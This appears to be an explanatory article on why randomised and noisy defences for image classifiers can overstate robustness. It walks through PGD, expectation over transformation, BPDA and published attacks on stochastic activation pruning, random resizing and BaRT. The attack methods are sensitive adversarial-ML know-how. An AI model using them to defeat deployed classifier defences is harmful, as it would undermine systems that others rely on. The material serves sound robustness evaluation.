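# Why random and noisy inference can make a classifier look more robust than it is: attacks on stochastic defences, from software to analog hardware

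## Adversarial examples and classifiers that answer at random

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that takes in the pixels of a photograph and outputs a score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is its answer. An attacker who picks the right small changes to the pixels can change the answer from "cat" to "dog", while a person comparing the two pictures sees no important difference.

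Researchers have proposed many defences, some of which are stochastic, meaning that something random enters the computation when the model runs, so the same picture can get different answers on different runs. The randomness is meant to make it harder for an attacker to find a change to the picture that fools the classifier. People have made a similar claim for analog chips, whose circuits are inherently noisy. But randomness also interferes with the attacks that researchers use to measure robustness, so a defence that only disrupts those attacks scores well without making the classifier more robust.

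### What the attacker may do

Adversarial examples are only meaningful if the change to the image is limited, because otherwise the attacker could paste in a photograph of a dog. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) require an adversarial version x′ of an image x to be a small distance from x and to receive a label that differs from the true label of x. The largest distance allowed is the perturbation budget, ε. For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each one move up or down by at most 8.

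Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that such budgets match real threats poorly. They defend the practice by arguing that a model which fails under a small, well-defined budget will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic conditions too.

Two figures measure the outcome of an attack. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Attack success rate is the share of initially correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. A random model may get an image wrong on one run and right on the next, so which inputs count as initially correct can change between runs. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) therefore attacked every test image, including those the model had already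 got wrong.

The budget is one part of a threat model, which also includes the attacker's goal (any error, or one particular wrong label) and the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the network, its weights and the defence. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and may only be able to send inputs, sometimes a limited number, and read the scores or labels. Black-box attackers can still succeed by training a substitute network and finding adversarial examples for it, because these often fool the real target too.

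Following a rule from cryptography, Carlini and colleagues say that the defender should assume the attacker knows the method, and may keep secret only something that is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying. Randomness drawn fresh at each run meets this rule, provided its distribution is public. A single random vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Athalye and colleagues likewise assume an attacker with access to everything except the random values that the model will draw at test time.

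### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it. It needs a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the network with weights θ gives the true label y a low score. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for every pixel, whether a higher value would raise the loss or lower it. One step of the attack is

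$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

Each iteration of the attack computes the gradient of the loss at the current image $x^t$, keeps only the sign of each component, and moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit, which keeps the perturbation within the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. An older attack, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, takes a single step of size ε.

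Mądry and colleagues found evidence that PGD comes near the worst case. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images, and the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But they tested networks that give the same answer every time. If a network has a random component, the gradient in the formula is itself random, so the experiment doesn't show what PGD will find.

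### The random ingredient

We can write a random classifier as f(x, ω), where x is the input and ω is all the randomness in the computation. The classifier draws a new ω for each query. If ω is fixed, f is an ordinary network. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) uses an equivalent definition, which covers networks that have random weights, switch off units at random, or add noise to the input.

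In all of those, ω comes from a random number generator. The defender chose its distribution, can publish it, and can reset the generator to replay a draw exactly. Analog in-memory computing uses currents and conductances to multiply inputs by weights inside the memory that stores the weights. There, ω comes from the physics of the devices, so the defender knows its distribution only as well as measurement allows and cannot replay a draw. An error that arises when the chip is programmed and stays constant afterwards belongs to f, much like the fixed random vector that an attacker can subtract.

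### Four ways to count a success

Suppose an attacker has produced x′, and let p be the probability, over draws of ω, that the classifier mislabels x′. Whether the attack has succeeded depends on how we count successes.

1. *One draw is wrong.* The tester runs the classifier once and takes the label. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, build their theory on this rule: the loss on an input is p, and the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that makes p largest.
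2. *The majority of many draws is wrong.* The classifier runs many times and the most frequent label wins. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a version that draws all the random values in advance and keeps them, which makes the vote deterministic.
3. *The averaged score is wrong.* The classifier averages its scores over many draws and picks the label with the highest average. Däubener and Fischer define a prediction this way. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) sets the averaging rule against the single draw for a collection of networks: pick one network by chance and use its label, or add up the scores of all of them.
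4. *At least one of k tries is wrong.* The attacker submits the same x′ up to k times and needs a single error. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the resulting weakness the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

Suppose a classifier with two possible labels mislabels an image of a cat with probability p = 0.3 on each independent draw. A test with one draw per image classifies it correctly 70% of the time, and a majority vote over 101 draws is wrong less than once in ten thousand. If the "cat" score is 0.9 on the correct draws and 0.3 on the others, it averages 0.72, which also gives the right label. The image therefore looks robust by the vote, by the average and usually by a single draw, but an attacker with ten tries gets at least one error with probability $1 - 0.7^{10}$,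 or about 97%.

The vote and the average can also disagree. If "cat" scores 0.6 on the good draws and 0.1 on the bad ones, the average falls to 0.45 and the averaged score gives the wrong answer, though 70% of draws still give "cat". A vote gives a consistent answer only if it uses many draws. With five draws per vote, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time, so the vote is still a random classifier.

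Athalye and colleagues also apply a much stricter standard to their own attacks on random defences, counting a success only when the classifier errs on ten runs out of ten. By that standard, an attack on the cat succeeds about six times in a million. The standard is sensible for researchers who want to show beyond argument that a defence is broken, since any weaker one would give them more successes, but it is a poor guide to what a deployed system can withstand. Lucas and colleagues consider settings where an attacker can make queries easily and with little risk, and gains a lot from a single evasion. The rule that matters in those settings is "at least one of k".

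### Rarer, or only harder to find

A high robust accuracy can mean that few adversarial examples exist within the budget, or that many exist and the attack failed to find them. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's obscurity to an attack as $L - \hat{L}$. Here $L$ is the true adversarial risk, the average over inputs of the worst loss anywhere within the budget, and $\hat{L}$ is the average loss at the points the attack finds. An attack can't find a point within the budget with a higher loss than the worst one, so $\hat{L}$ is never larger than $L$, and measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

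Uesato and colleagues retested a defence called the High-level Guided Denoiser on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a budget of 2/255. Their stronger attack reduced its accuracy from the 75% found in the original evaluation to 0%. Adversarial training, which trains a network on the adversarial examples that PGD finds for it, has held up better. Athalye and colleagues attacked the network of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and could not reduce its accuracy below the claimed 47% at a budget of about 8/255.

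Gradient masking makes adversarial examples harder to find by gradient without making them rarer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes it as breaking the optimiser while leaving the boundaries between classes roughly where they were. Adversarial examples made on a substitute network can therefore still fool the masked model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), such examples fooled a model hardened against small perturbations at rates of up to 71.25%. A gradient can be useless because it is close to zero or points the wrong way, and *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) adds that it can be too noisy, which applies directly to random classifiers. A PGD step computed from one draw of ω raises the loss for that draw, but the next step uses another draw and may undo it. The remedy is to average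 the gradient over several draws at each step, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT).

Zhang and colleagues showed the effect in a defence that shrinks each image to several resolutions, adds noise, and combines the predictions of several layers of the network. They plotted the loss over a two-dimensional slice of the space of images. The surface was spiky when the random draw varied from point to point. Using the same draw at every point made it far smoother, though one significant local minimum remained. Averaging over many draws also smoothed it on the large scale. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the defence's robust accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and about 11% under Zhang and colleagues' own attack.

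Like the noise, the rule that combined the layers masked gradients, although it contains nothing random. PGD with 500 steps reduced accuracy to 54.0%. Preparing the attack on a copy of the model that took a plain average over the layers reduced it to 32.6%, and adding EOT reduced it to 27.5%. The rest of the drop came from more steps, a different loss and as many as 100 draws per step, so the figures do not cleanly separate the effect of the randomness. They are also based on only 100 test images.

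It would be too quick to conclude that randomness can only ever mask. Däubener and Fischer point to an effect that survives averaging. The attacker computes a perturbation δ from one set of draws, and the classifier then judges it with another, so the boundary the attacker aimed at is not quite the boundary that counts. For a classifier whose scores are linear in the input, they prove that the attack fails exactly when, for every wrong label c,

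$$\frac{f_y - f_c}{\|\nabla_x (f_y - f_c)\|_2\,\cos\alpha_c} > \|\delta\|_2 .$$

The scores and gradients here are those of the draws used for the prediction, and $\alpha_c$ is the angle between δ and the direction that leads most directly to label c. If the angle is 90 degrees or more, no perturbation in the direction of δ reaches c, whatever its length. The attacker can make the angle zero when there is no noise, but with noise it is almost never exactly zero, so the attacker needs a longer perturbation. Using more draws during the attack shrinks the angle, but no finite number removes it. The noise therefore helps a defender who has to answer only once, but an attacker who can resubmit the input gets a new chance with each draw because the boundary shifts.

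Any stochastic defence, in software or on a chip, should be tested against an attacker who knows about the noise. This attacker knows the distribution of ω but not the next draw, and uses an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that particular defence. Some of the usual checks for masking are weaker for stochastic defences. A common one is to try attacks that use no gradients, but Carlini and colleagues found in a 2019 survey that these did badly against random models, so their failure is weak evidence of robustness. A better check, also from Carlini and colleagues, is to fix the randomness to one value and confirm that the attack then works. The extra computation needed to average over draws does not make a defence more robust. Athalye and colleagues argue that robustness has not increased if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

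## Random pruning and random resizing, broken in 2018

In 2018 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, accepted two defences that make new random choices on every run. Random pruning sets some of the network's internal values to zero. Random resizing changes the picture's size and position before it enters the network. A defender can add either to an existing network without retraining it. Both had scored well in their inventors' tests, but Athalye and colleagues soon reported attacks that reduced the accuracy of both to 0%. The result for random resizing is still valid. The result for random pruning came from faulty code, but researchers published an attack that works on the real defence in 2020.

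### Pruning activations

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) proposed keeping only a random selection of a layer's activations, with large ones more likely to be kept. For a layer with activations $h_1, \dots, h_a$, stochastic activation pruning (SAP) works as follows.

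1. Give each activation a probability in proportion to its size, $p_j = |h_j| / \sum_k |h_k|$.
2. Draw r times from this distribution, with replacement. Keep every activation that comes up at least once, which happens with probability $1-(1-p_j)^r$, and set the others to zero.
3. Divide each survivor by its probability of surviving. Averaged over many runs, the activation then has its original value.

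Suppose a layer has the activations 5, 3, 1 and 1, and r is 4. The 5 survives 94% of the time, the 3 survives 76%, and each 1 survives 34%. A 1 that survives is scaled up to 1/0.344, or about 2.91, to make up for the runs in which it is zero.

Dhillon and colleagues took the idea from game theory. In a zero-sum game between an attacker and a defender, each side's best strategy is generally random. That argument does not determine which random strategy is best, so only experiments can show whether pruning helps.

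The SAP paper tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small classifier, and averaged the output of several runs to get each answer. The best setting made as many draws in each layer as the layer had activations, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 6.5 percentage points. The paper also tested SAP against an attacker who knows about the pruning. The single-step attack averaged the gradient over 100 random prunings, and over 1,000 in one test. The multi-step attack averaged it over ten at each step. Its results are below, with the attack budget in pixel levels.

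| Network and source of the attacker's gradient | Budget 0 | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network, its own gradient | 89.8% | 66.3% | 50.1% | 31.0% |
| SAP, its own gradient, ten draws per step | 83.3% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| SAP, gradient of the undefended network | 83.3% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 50.8% |

The third row casts doubt on the large gain in robustness that the second row seems to show. An attacker who ignored the pruning did far better than one who tried to account for it. Dhillon and colleagues attribute this to multi-step attacks on SAP being noisy and needing a lot of computation. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern among the signs of masked gradients. Full access to a model can't make an attacker weaker, so if an attack does better without the model's own gradients, those gradients must be misleading.

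The multi-step attack also used few steps. It moved each pixel by one level per step for as many steps as the budget had levels, which was four at the largest budget in the table. Athalye and colleagues use between 100 and 10,000 steps.

At a budget of 1, the multi-step attack takes a single step, which isolates the effect of the number of draws. SAP's accuracy was 82.0% when the attack used ten draws and about 78.5% when it used a hundred. Attacking with the gradient of the undefended network, which requires no draws, reduced SAP's accuracy to 75.2%.

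Dhillon and colleagues tested several other kinds of randomness in the same way. They added Gaussian noise to the weights or activations, multiplied them by random factors, pruned the weights at random, and switched off activations with equal probability (dropout). None of these methods made the network noticeably more robust, and the researchers left open why SAP was different.

### Resizing and padding

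Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, randomised the network's input and left the network itself unchanged. Their classifiers normally take pictures of 299 × 299 pixels. The defence picks a random whole number r from 299 to 330, resizes the picture to r × r, and places it at a random position on a blank canvas of 331 × 331. Each size allows $(331-r+1)^2$ positions, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position in total.

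They tested this on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all four of their networks had classified correctly. With the random layers added, the networks still classified between 97.3% and 99.3% of these correctly without an attack. They considered three attackers. The first didn't know about the random layers and attacked the original network. The second knew about them and attacked the network with the layers fixed to one pattern, which put the picture in the centre. The third attacked 21 fixed patterns at once: four sizes in each of the four corners and the centre, plus the full-size picture. All three used the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) and two multi-step attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The accuracy of the defended Inception-v3 network was as follows.

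| Attack | Unaware of the defence | One fixed pattern | 21 fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 10 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The Carlini–Wagner images cut accuracy to 0.6% on the 21 patterns the attacker had used but failed on most others, because the attack had overfitted to those 21. Carlini–Wagner also looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, which leaves the image close to the boundary between two classes, where a slight shift of the picture can undo the attack. FGSM uses its whole perturbation budget even when a smaller change would be enough, which may be why its images survived the shifts better.

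Another experiment by Xie and colleagues shows how little of this robustness depended on randomness. They padded 330 × 330 pixel images to 331 × 331, which leaves four possible positions. They attacked three of the positions and tested on the fourth, with no random choice. The model still classified 97.2% of the DeepFool images and 70.2% of the Carlini–Wagner images correctly. An attacker who knew the position would have attacked it directly. The experiment measured how fragile the perturbations were, and the same fragility must account for much of the robustness in the table.

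Xie and colleagues recognised that the strongest attacker would consider every pattern, but they called this "computationally impossible" because an attack that fooled the network under all 12,528 patterns at once would take extremely long and might not converge. They entered the defence in a public contest, placing the random layers before an adversarially trained network and averaging its answers over 30 patterns. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* reports that the defence came second of 107 entries and scored 0.924, while the adversarially trained network alone scored 0.773. But the contest used the same attack images for every entry, so it did not test the defence against an attacker who had prepared for random resizing.

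### Expectation over transformation

The method that made the "impossible" attack practical came from work on physical objects. If someone prints an adversarial image and photographs it, the angle, the light and the camera's noise all change the picture, and the perturbation often stops working. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, treated all of these changes as one random transformation t and searched for an object that fools the classifier on average over t. For a wrong label $y_t$ that the attacker has chosen, they maximised

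$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\right].$$

The first term is large when the classifier confidently gives the transformed object the wrong label. The second penalises visible differences from the original, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

For solid objects, they simulated 40 views at each step, at least eight of them new, and adjusted the surface colours to raise the average. They then 3D-printed a turtle with these colours and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong class in 16, and a turtle in 2. They pointed out that defences which randomly transform the input are not secure, because the attacker can use the defence's own transformation as t.

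This is where expectation over transformation (EOT) began. To see why it works, let ℓ(x, ω) be the loss on the image x when the classifier draws ω. The attacker wants to raise the average loss, and so needs its gradient. If ω can take only finitely many values, like the 12,528 patterns, the average is a sum in which each value's loss counts in proportion to its probability P(ω). The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

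$$\nabla_x \sum_\omega P(\omega)\,\ell(x,\omega) = \sum_\omega P(\omega)\,\nabla_x \ell(x,\omega).$$

The right-hand side is the average gradient. It holds for continuous noise too, under mild smoothness conditions, and in both cases it requires that the probabilities do not depend on x. An attacker can estimate this average from n independent draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_\omega[\ell(x,\omega)] = \mathbb{E}_\omega[\nabla_x \ell(x,\omega)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x \ell(x,\omega_i).$$

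PGD with EOT uses this estimate as its gradient and draws new patterns at every step, because an attack that keeps the same 21 patterns can overfit to them.

The number of draws an attacker needs depends on how much the gradient varies between draws. Suppose that for one pixel the gradient has mean 1 and standard deviation 5. The attacker should increase the pixel, but a single draw is often negative. The average of n draws has standard deviation $5/\sqrt{n}$, and if it is roughly normal, its sign is right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{n}/5)$, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The probability is 58% for one draw, 74% for ten, 84% for 25 and 98% for 100. A pixel with a mean of 0.1 and the same standard deviation would need 10,000 draws to reach 98%, but changing it would also affect the loss much less.

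If every pixel were like the first one, a small step based on a single draw would move 58% of the pixels the right way and 42% the wrong way, so it would raise the average loss by about 16% as much as a step with the exact gradient. A step based on 100 draws would raise it by about 95% as much. Since single-draw steps still raise the loss on average and their errors partly cancel, plain PGD with enough steps may work against some random defences.

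The number of possible patterns does not appear in these formulas. A sample of resized pictures gives the average gradient with an accuracy that depends on the spread and on n, just as an opinion poll of a thousand people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. The attacker can therefore use a sample at each step instead of computing all 12,528 gradients, which Xie and colleagues rightly considered impractical.

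### The attacks on the two defences

Athalye and colleagues applied EOT to random resizing on Inception-v3, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) for pixel values between 0 and 1. They set a harder task than Xie and colleagues had, requiring the classifier to give a wrong label chosen at random for each image. They kept to their standard of ten errors in ten runs. The attack had a 100% success rate, and accuracy fell to 0.0%. They do not say how many draws they used per step.

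They compare this with the 32.8% accuracy that Xie and colleagues measured on this network under their strongest attack, single-step FGSM with a budget of 10/255. EOT lowered accuracy much further with smaller changes to the images. Its perturbations fooled the classifier ten times in a row on practically every image, so they must work for nearly all of the patterns. The random layers had therefore only kept earlier attacks from finding perturbations that existed within the budget. The result is for an ordinary network, not the adversarially trained one that Xie and colleagues entered in the contest.

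Against SAP, Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over ten draws per step. They also had to fix a numerical problem, because dividing by survival probabilities close to zero produced enormous gradients. They reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 (about 4/255) and to 0% at 0.031. By the ten-run standard, accuracy at 0.031 was below 10%.

These figures come from a re-implementation of SAP, used by Athalye and colleagues, with a flaw that made the defence weaker than it should have been. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020), written by an inventor of SAP and one of the people who attacked it, reported the flaw and stated that the 2018 EOT attack is not effective against a correct version.

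### When averaging fails

EOT can fail because the attacker uses too few draws, which more computation fixes. It can also fail because the attacker averages over the wrong distribution. The average then converges to the gradient of a different classifier, however many draws the attacker takes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues therefore give no guarantee for views outside the distribution they chose. Their turtle suggests that a rough model of the distribution can be enough if it is broad. They could not describe the lighting or the printer's colour errors exactly, so they allowed generous ranges for both, and the turtle still fooled the classifier in most photographs. A broader distribution usually requires a larger perturbation.

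Another obstacle is a step that the attacker cannot differentiate. If a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few levels, a tiny change in a pixel almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere, and averaging many zero gradients still gives zero. Athalye and colleagues introduced the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for such cases.

A network computes its gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the input through the layers to get the loss, and the backward pass runs from the loss back to the input, multiplying the derivatives of the layers. BPDA leaves the forward pass as it is, with the real defence in place. On the backward pass it replaces the troublesome step g with a smooth function that has similar outputs. Many defences clean or re-encode the image so that g(x) is close to x. The identity function, whose derivative is 1, can then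 stand in for g, and the approximation is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker passes the image through the defence, computes the gradient of the undefended network at the result, and uses it to change the original image. The gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth function on the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker or made it fail, presumably because the attacker is then optimising against a different model from the real one.

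Thermometer encoding shows how much difference BPDA can make. This defence turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, like the mercury in a thermometer, and contains nothing random. Its inventors' own attack left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to replace each jump from zero to one with a ramp on the backward pass, and reduced accuracy to 1% at half that budget and 0% at the full budget.

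Some defences are both random and non-differentiable. Another ICLR paper of that year included two such defences. One deleted random pixels and filled the gaps by optimisation, and the other rebuilt the image from patches of clean photographs. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to get a gradient for each random draw and EOT to average the gradients. Accuracy again fell to 0%, and the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label every time.

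BPDA also broke SAP. Dhillon and Carlini used the undefended network's gradients on the backward pass and reduced the accuracy of correctly implemented SAP to 0.1%. This is consistent with the last row of the 2018 table for SAP, where the undefended network's gradient worked better than SAP's own.

The formulas suggest that averaging went wrong here because the derivation of EOT requires that the probabilities of the draws do not depend on the image. In SAP they do, because a change in the image changes the activations, which determine the chances of surviving. Take the layer with activations 5, 3, 1 and 1 again, and suppose that one of the 1s falls to 0.5. Its chance of surviving drops from 34% to 19%, but its value when it survives only drops from 2.91 to 2.57, so most of the effect is in the chance of surviving. A gradient computed for one draw includes only the change in value, and averaging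 over more draws can't recover the change in the chance of surviving. The identity function avoids the problem because SAP rescales the survivors so that the average output of the pruning step equals its input.

This would also answer the question that Dhillon and colleagues left open. Gaussian noise, dropout and random pruning of weights all use probabilities that do not depend on the image, so the averaged gradient was correct for them, and they gave no protection. This explanation is an inference, and it assumes that the attack code differentiated through the division in SAP's third step, as standard software does by default.

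BPDA is not guaranteed to help either. Dhillon and Carlini warn that it can weaken an attack, as one would expect when the stand-in is poor and the true gradient is usable. A tester should try the attack with and without it.

Dhillon and colleagues had already considered an attacker who knows the defence, written down the averaged gradient, and used up to 1,000 draws, but their evaluation was still too weak. This was not unusual. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that got around thirteen later defences from leading conferences, even though the inventors had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks.

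Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) take a more favourable view of randomness in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*. They tested three defences that randomise the input: random cropping and rescaling, classification from random points around the image, and their own method, which adds noise to every pixel and then removes detail. BPDA and EOT defeated all three, but the attacks needed more steps or larger perturbations as the defences became more random. Sharad and colleagues conclude that randomness may be useful where an attacker has to work in real time or can make only very small changes. Extra steps only add computing time, but if the attacker really needs a larger perturbation, the classifier is more robust at a fixed perturbation budget.

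## Defences that transform the input at random

EOT averages the gradient over random draws, so the natural response for a defender was to add more randomness. Random resizing changes a picture in only one way, whereas a defence that swirls, recolours, blurs and compresses it, in a new order each time, should produce gradients that agree much less from one draw to the next. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) built such a defence, BaRT, in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, and claimed that it withstood even PGD on ImageNet.

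### The barrage

BaRT uses 25 image transforms, including added noise, JPEG compression, zooming, swirling and conversion to greyscale. For each picture, it picks k of them at random and applies them in random order, each at a random strength, before passing the result to the network. With k set to ten, the formula in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives 25!/15!, or about 12 trillion, possible sequences, even before counting the strengths. As with random resizing, the number of possibilities doesn't by itself stop an attacker who samples from them, but the variety of transforms spreads the gradients more widely, so the attacker needs more draws to get a good average gradient.

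NVIDIA's post about the work, *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, gives these ImageNet results. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct label has the highest score, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it is among the five highest.

| Network | Top-1, no attack | Top-1, attacked | Top-5, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 76% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
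| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 78% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, k = 5 | 65% | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, k = 10 | 65% | 36% | 57% |

The claimed "24x" improvement is 36% divided by 1.5%, so much of it comes from how badly the adversarially trained network did. With ten transforms, attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label never succeeded.

The team evaluated BaRT carefully. They first confirmed that they could break every transform on its own, then attacked the full defence with EOT, using 40 draws per step, and with BPDA, which supplies a substitute gradient where a transform has none. The attacks took almost a year of computing time on one of NVIDIA's DGX servers. NVIDIA counts this in BaRT's favour, by analogy with cryptography, where breaking a code is possible but takes an impractical amount of computation, though the analogy holds only if no other attack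 needs less computation.

### Why the attack on BaRT was weak

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, looked for a better attack on BaRT. BaRT's inventors gave them details but could not release the code or the trained network, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255. Nobody in this exchange attacked the original ImageNet model again, so its 36% has not been directly refuted.

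For BPDA, the BaRT team had trained a small network to imitate each transform and used that network's gradient on the backward pass. Sitawarin and colleagues first compared this with the identity function, which ignores the transform on the backward pass, and with the exact gradient, which exists for most of the transforms. Every attack took 40 steps and used EOT. The table shows the accuracy that remained after each attack.

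| Gradient on the backward pass | Nearly all of BaRT's transforms | Differentiable transforms only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Imitation networks | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity function | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where available, otherwise imitation | 25.2% | n/a |
| Exact throughout | n/a | 26.1% |

The imitation networks did worse than using no model of the transforms. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, but cropping and rescaling a 224-pixel-wide image can move a pixel much further. The networks had learned from unaltered images, but in the barrage they received images that other transforms had already changed. The backward pass also multiplies the gradients of ten transforms, so one bad gradient can ruin the product. The networks' outputs were close to those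 of the real transforms, with a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel, but functions with similar values can have very different slopes.

### Reducing the noise in the gradient

Sitawarin and colleagues then dropped the transforms that have no usable gradient so they could study randomness separately. They tuned the rest with Bayesian optimisation, an automated search that uses earlier results to choose the next settings, so that they could attack the strongest version of the defence they could find. The best version on Imagenette drew 14 transforms at a time from 18 types and averaged its scores over 20 draws. It classified 89.0% of clean images correctly, and PGD with EOT reduced its accuracy only to 70.8%.

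More draws didn't help that attack. After 200 steps, accuracy was 74.8% with five draws per step, 74.5% with ten and 76.1% with twenty. If noise were the only problem, averaging over more draws should have helped, so the attack may be averaging the wrong quantity.

EOT in its usual form averages the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the true label on one draw. The gradient of this loss with respect to the true label's score has size $1-p_y$. A draw that the network gets confidently right, with $p_y = 0.99$, therefore has a weight of 0.01, and a draw with $p_y = 0.2$ has a weight of 0.8. The attack puts most of its effort into draws that already go wrong and little into those it still has to change. Sitawarin and colleagues averaged the raw scores first and then took the gap between the best wrong label and the true one:

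$$\max_{c \neq y} F_c(x) - F_y(x), \qquad F(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x, \omega_i).$$

With the new loss, every draw has the same weight, and more draws strengthen the attack. After 200 steps, accuracy was 70.7% with five draws, 66.6% with ten and 62.5% with twenty. The explanation based on weights is inferred from the formulas. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the gain to lower variance, which they measured and found to be highest for ordinary EOT and lowest for the new loss.

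They made three other changes that reduced the spread of the gradients or its effect:

- Within each step, all draws used the same selection of transforms in the same order. The strengths still varied, as did the random choice of whether to apply or skip each transform. This biases the estimate, but it reduced accuracy under the ordinary EOT attack from 70.8% to 51.4%.
- ResNet, the type of network they attacked, has shortcuts that carry a signal around each block of layers. They halved the gradient that came through the blocks, so that the part coming around them, which agrees better between draws, counted for more.
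- Each step followed a combination of several running averages of past gradients, with different memory lengths. This is a form of momentum, and it carries the averaging over from one step to the next.

The full attack reduced accuracy to 6.3%. Using momentum without the new loss reduced it only to 23%, and using the new loss and the shortcut method without momentum reduced it only to 51%. The attack took more than a thousand steps to level off, and in a talk on the work Sitawarin and colleagues advise using at least a few thousand steps.

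The BaRT paper reported that, with ten transforms, successive steps of its attack pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.016 (1 would mean the same line). Very noisy estimates of one good direction would look much the same, so this measurement does not establish the paper's conclusion that no single perturbation could beat so many combinations. The Imagenette result suggests that a good direction often exists.

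The defence did better on CIFAR-10. At 8/255 the strongest attack left it with 29.9% accuracy, against 0% for an undefended network, so the transforms may well add some real robustness there. Two non-random, adversarially trained networks kept 45.3% and 46.9%, with about the same accuracy as the random defence on clean images. Adding adversarial training to the random defence raised its accuracy under attack to 41.3% on CIFAR-10 but only to 8.7% on Imagenette. This training has to generate new adversarial examples constantly, and the noise slows that search just as it slows an attacker's. Sitawarin and colleagues had enough compute for only 50 attack steps per example.

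### Mixing in other images

Mixup inference is a 2020 defence for networks trained with mixup, a method that blends pairs of images and their labels. At inference, the defence blends the input with other images drawn at random, classifies each blend, and averages the predictions. Blending shrinks the attacker's perturbation along with the rest of the input, and the network has learned to behave predictably on blends.

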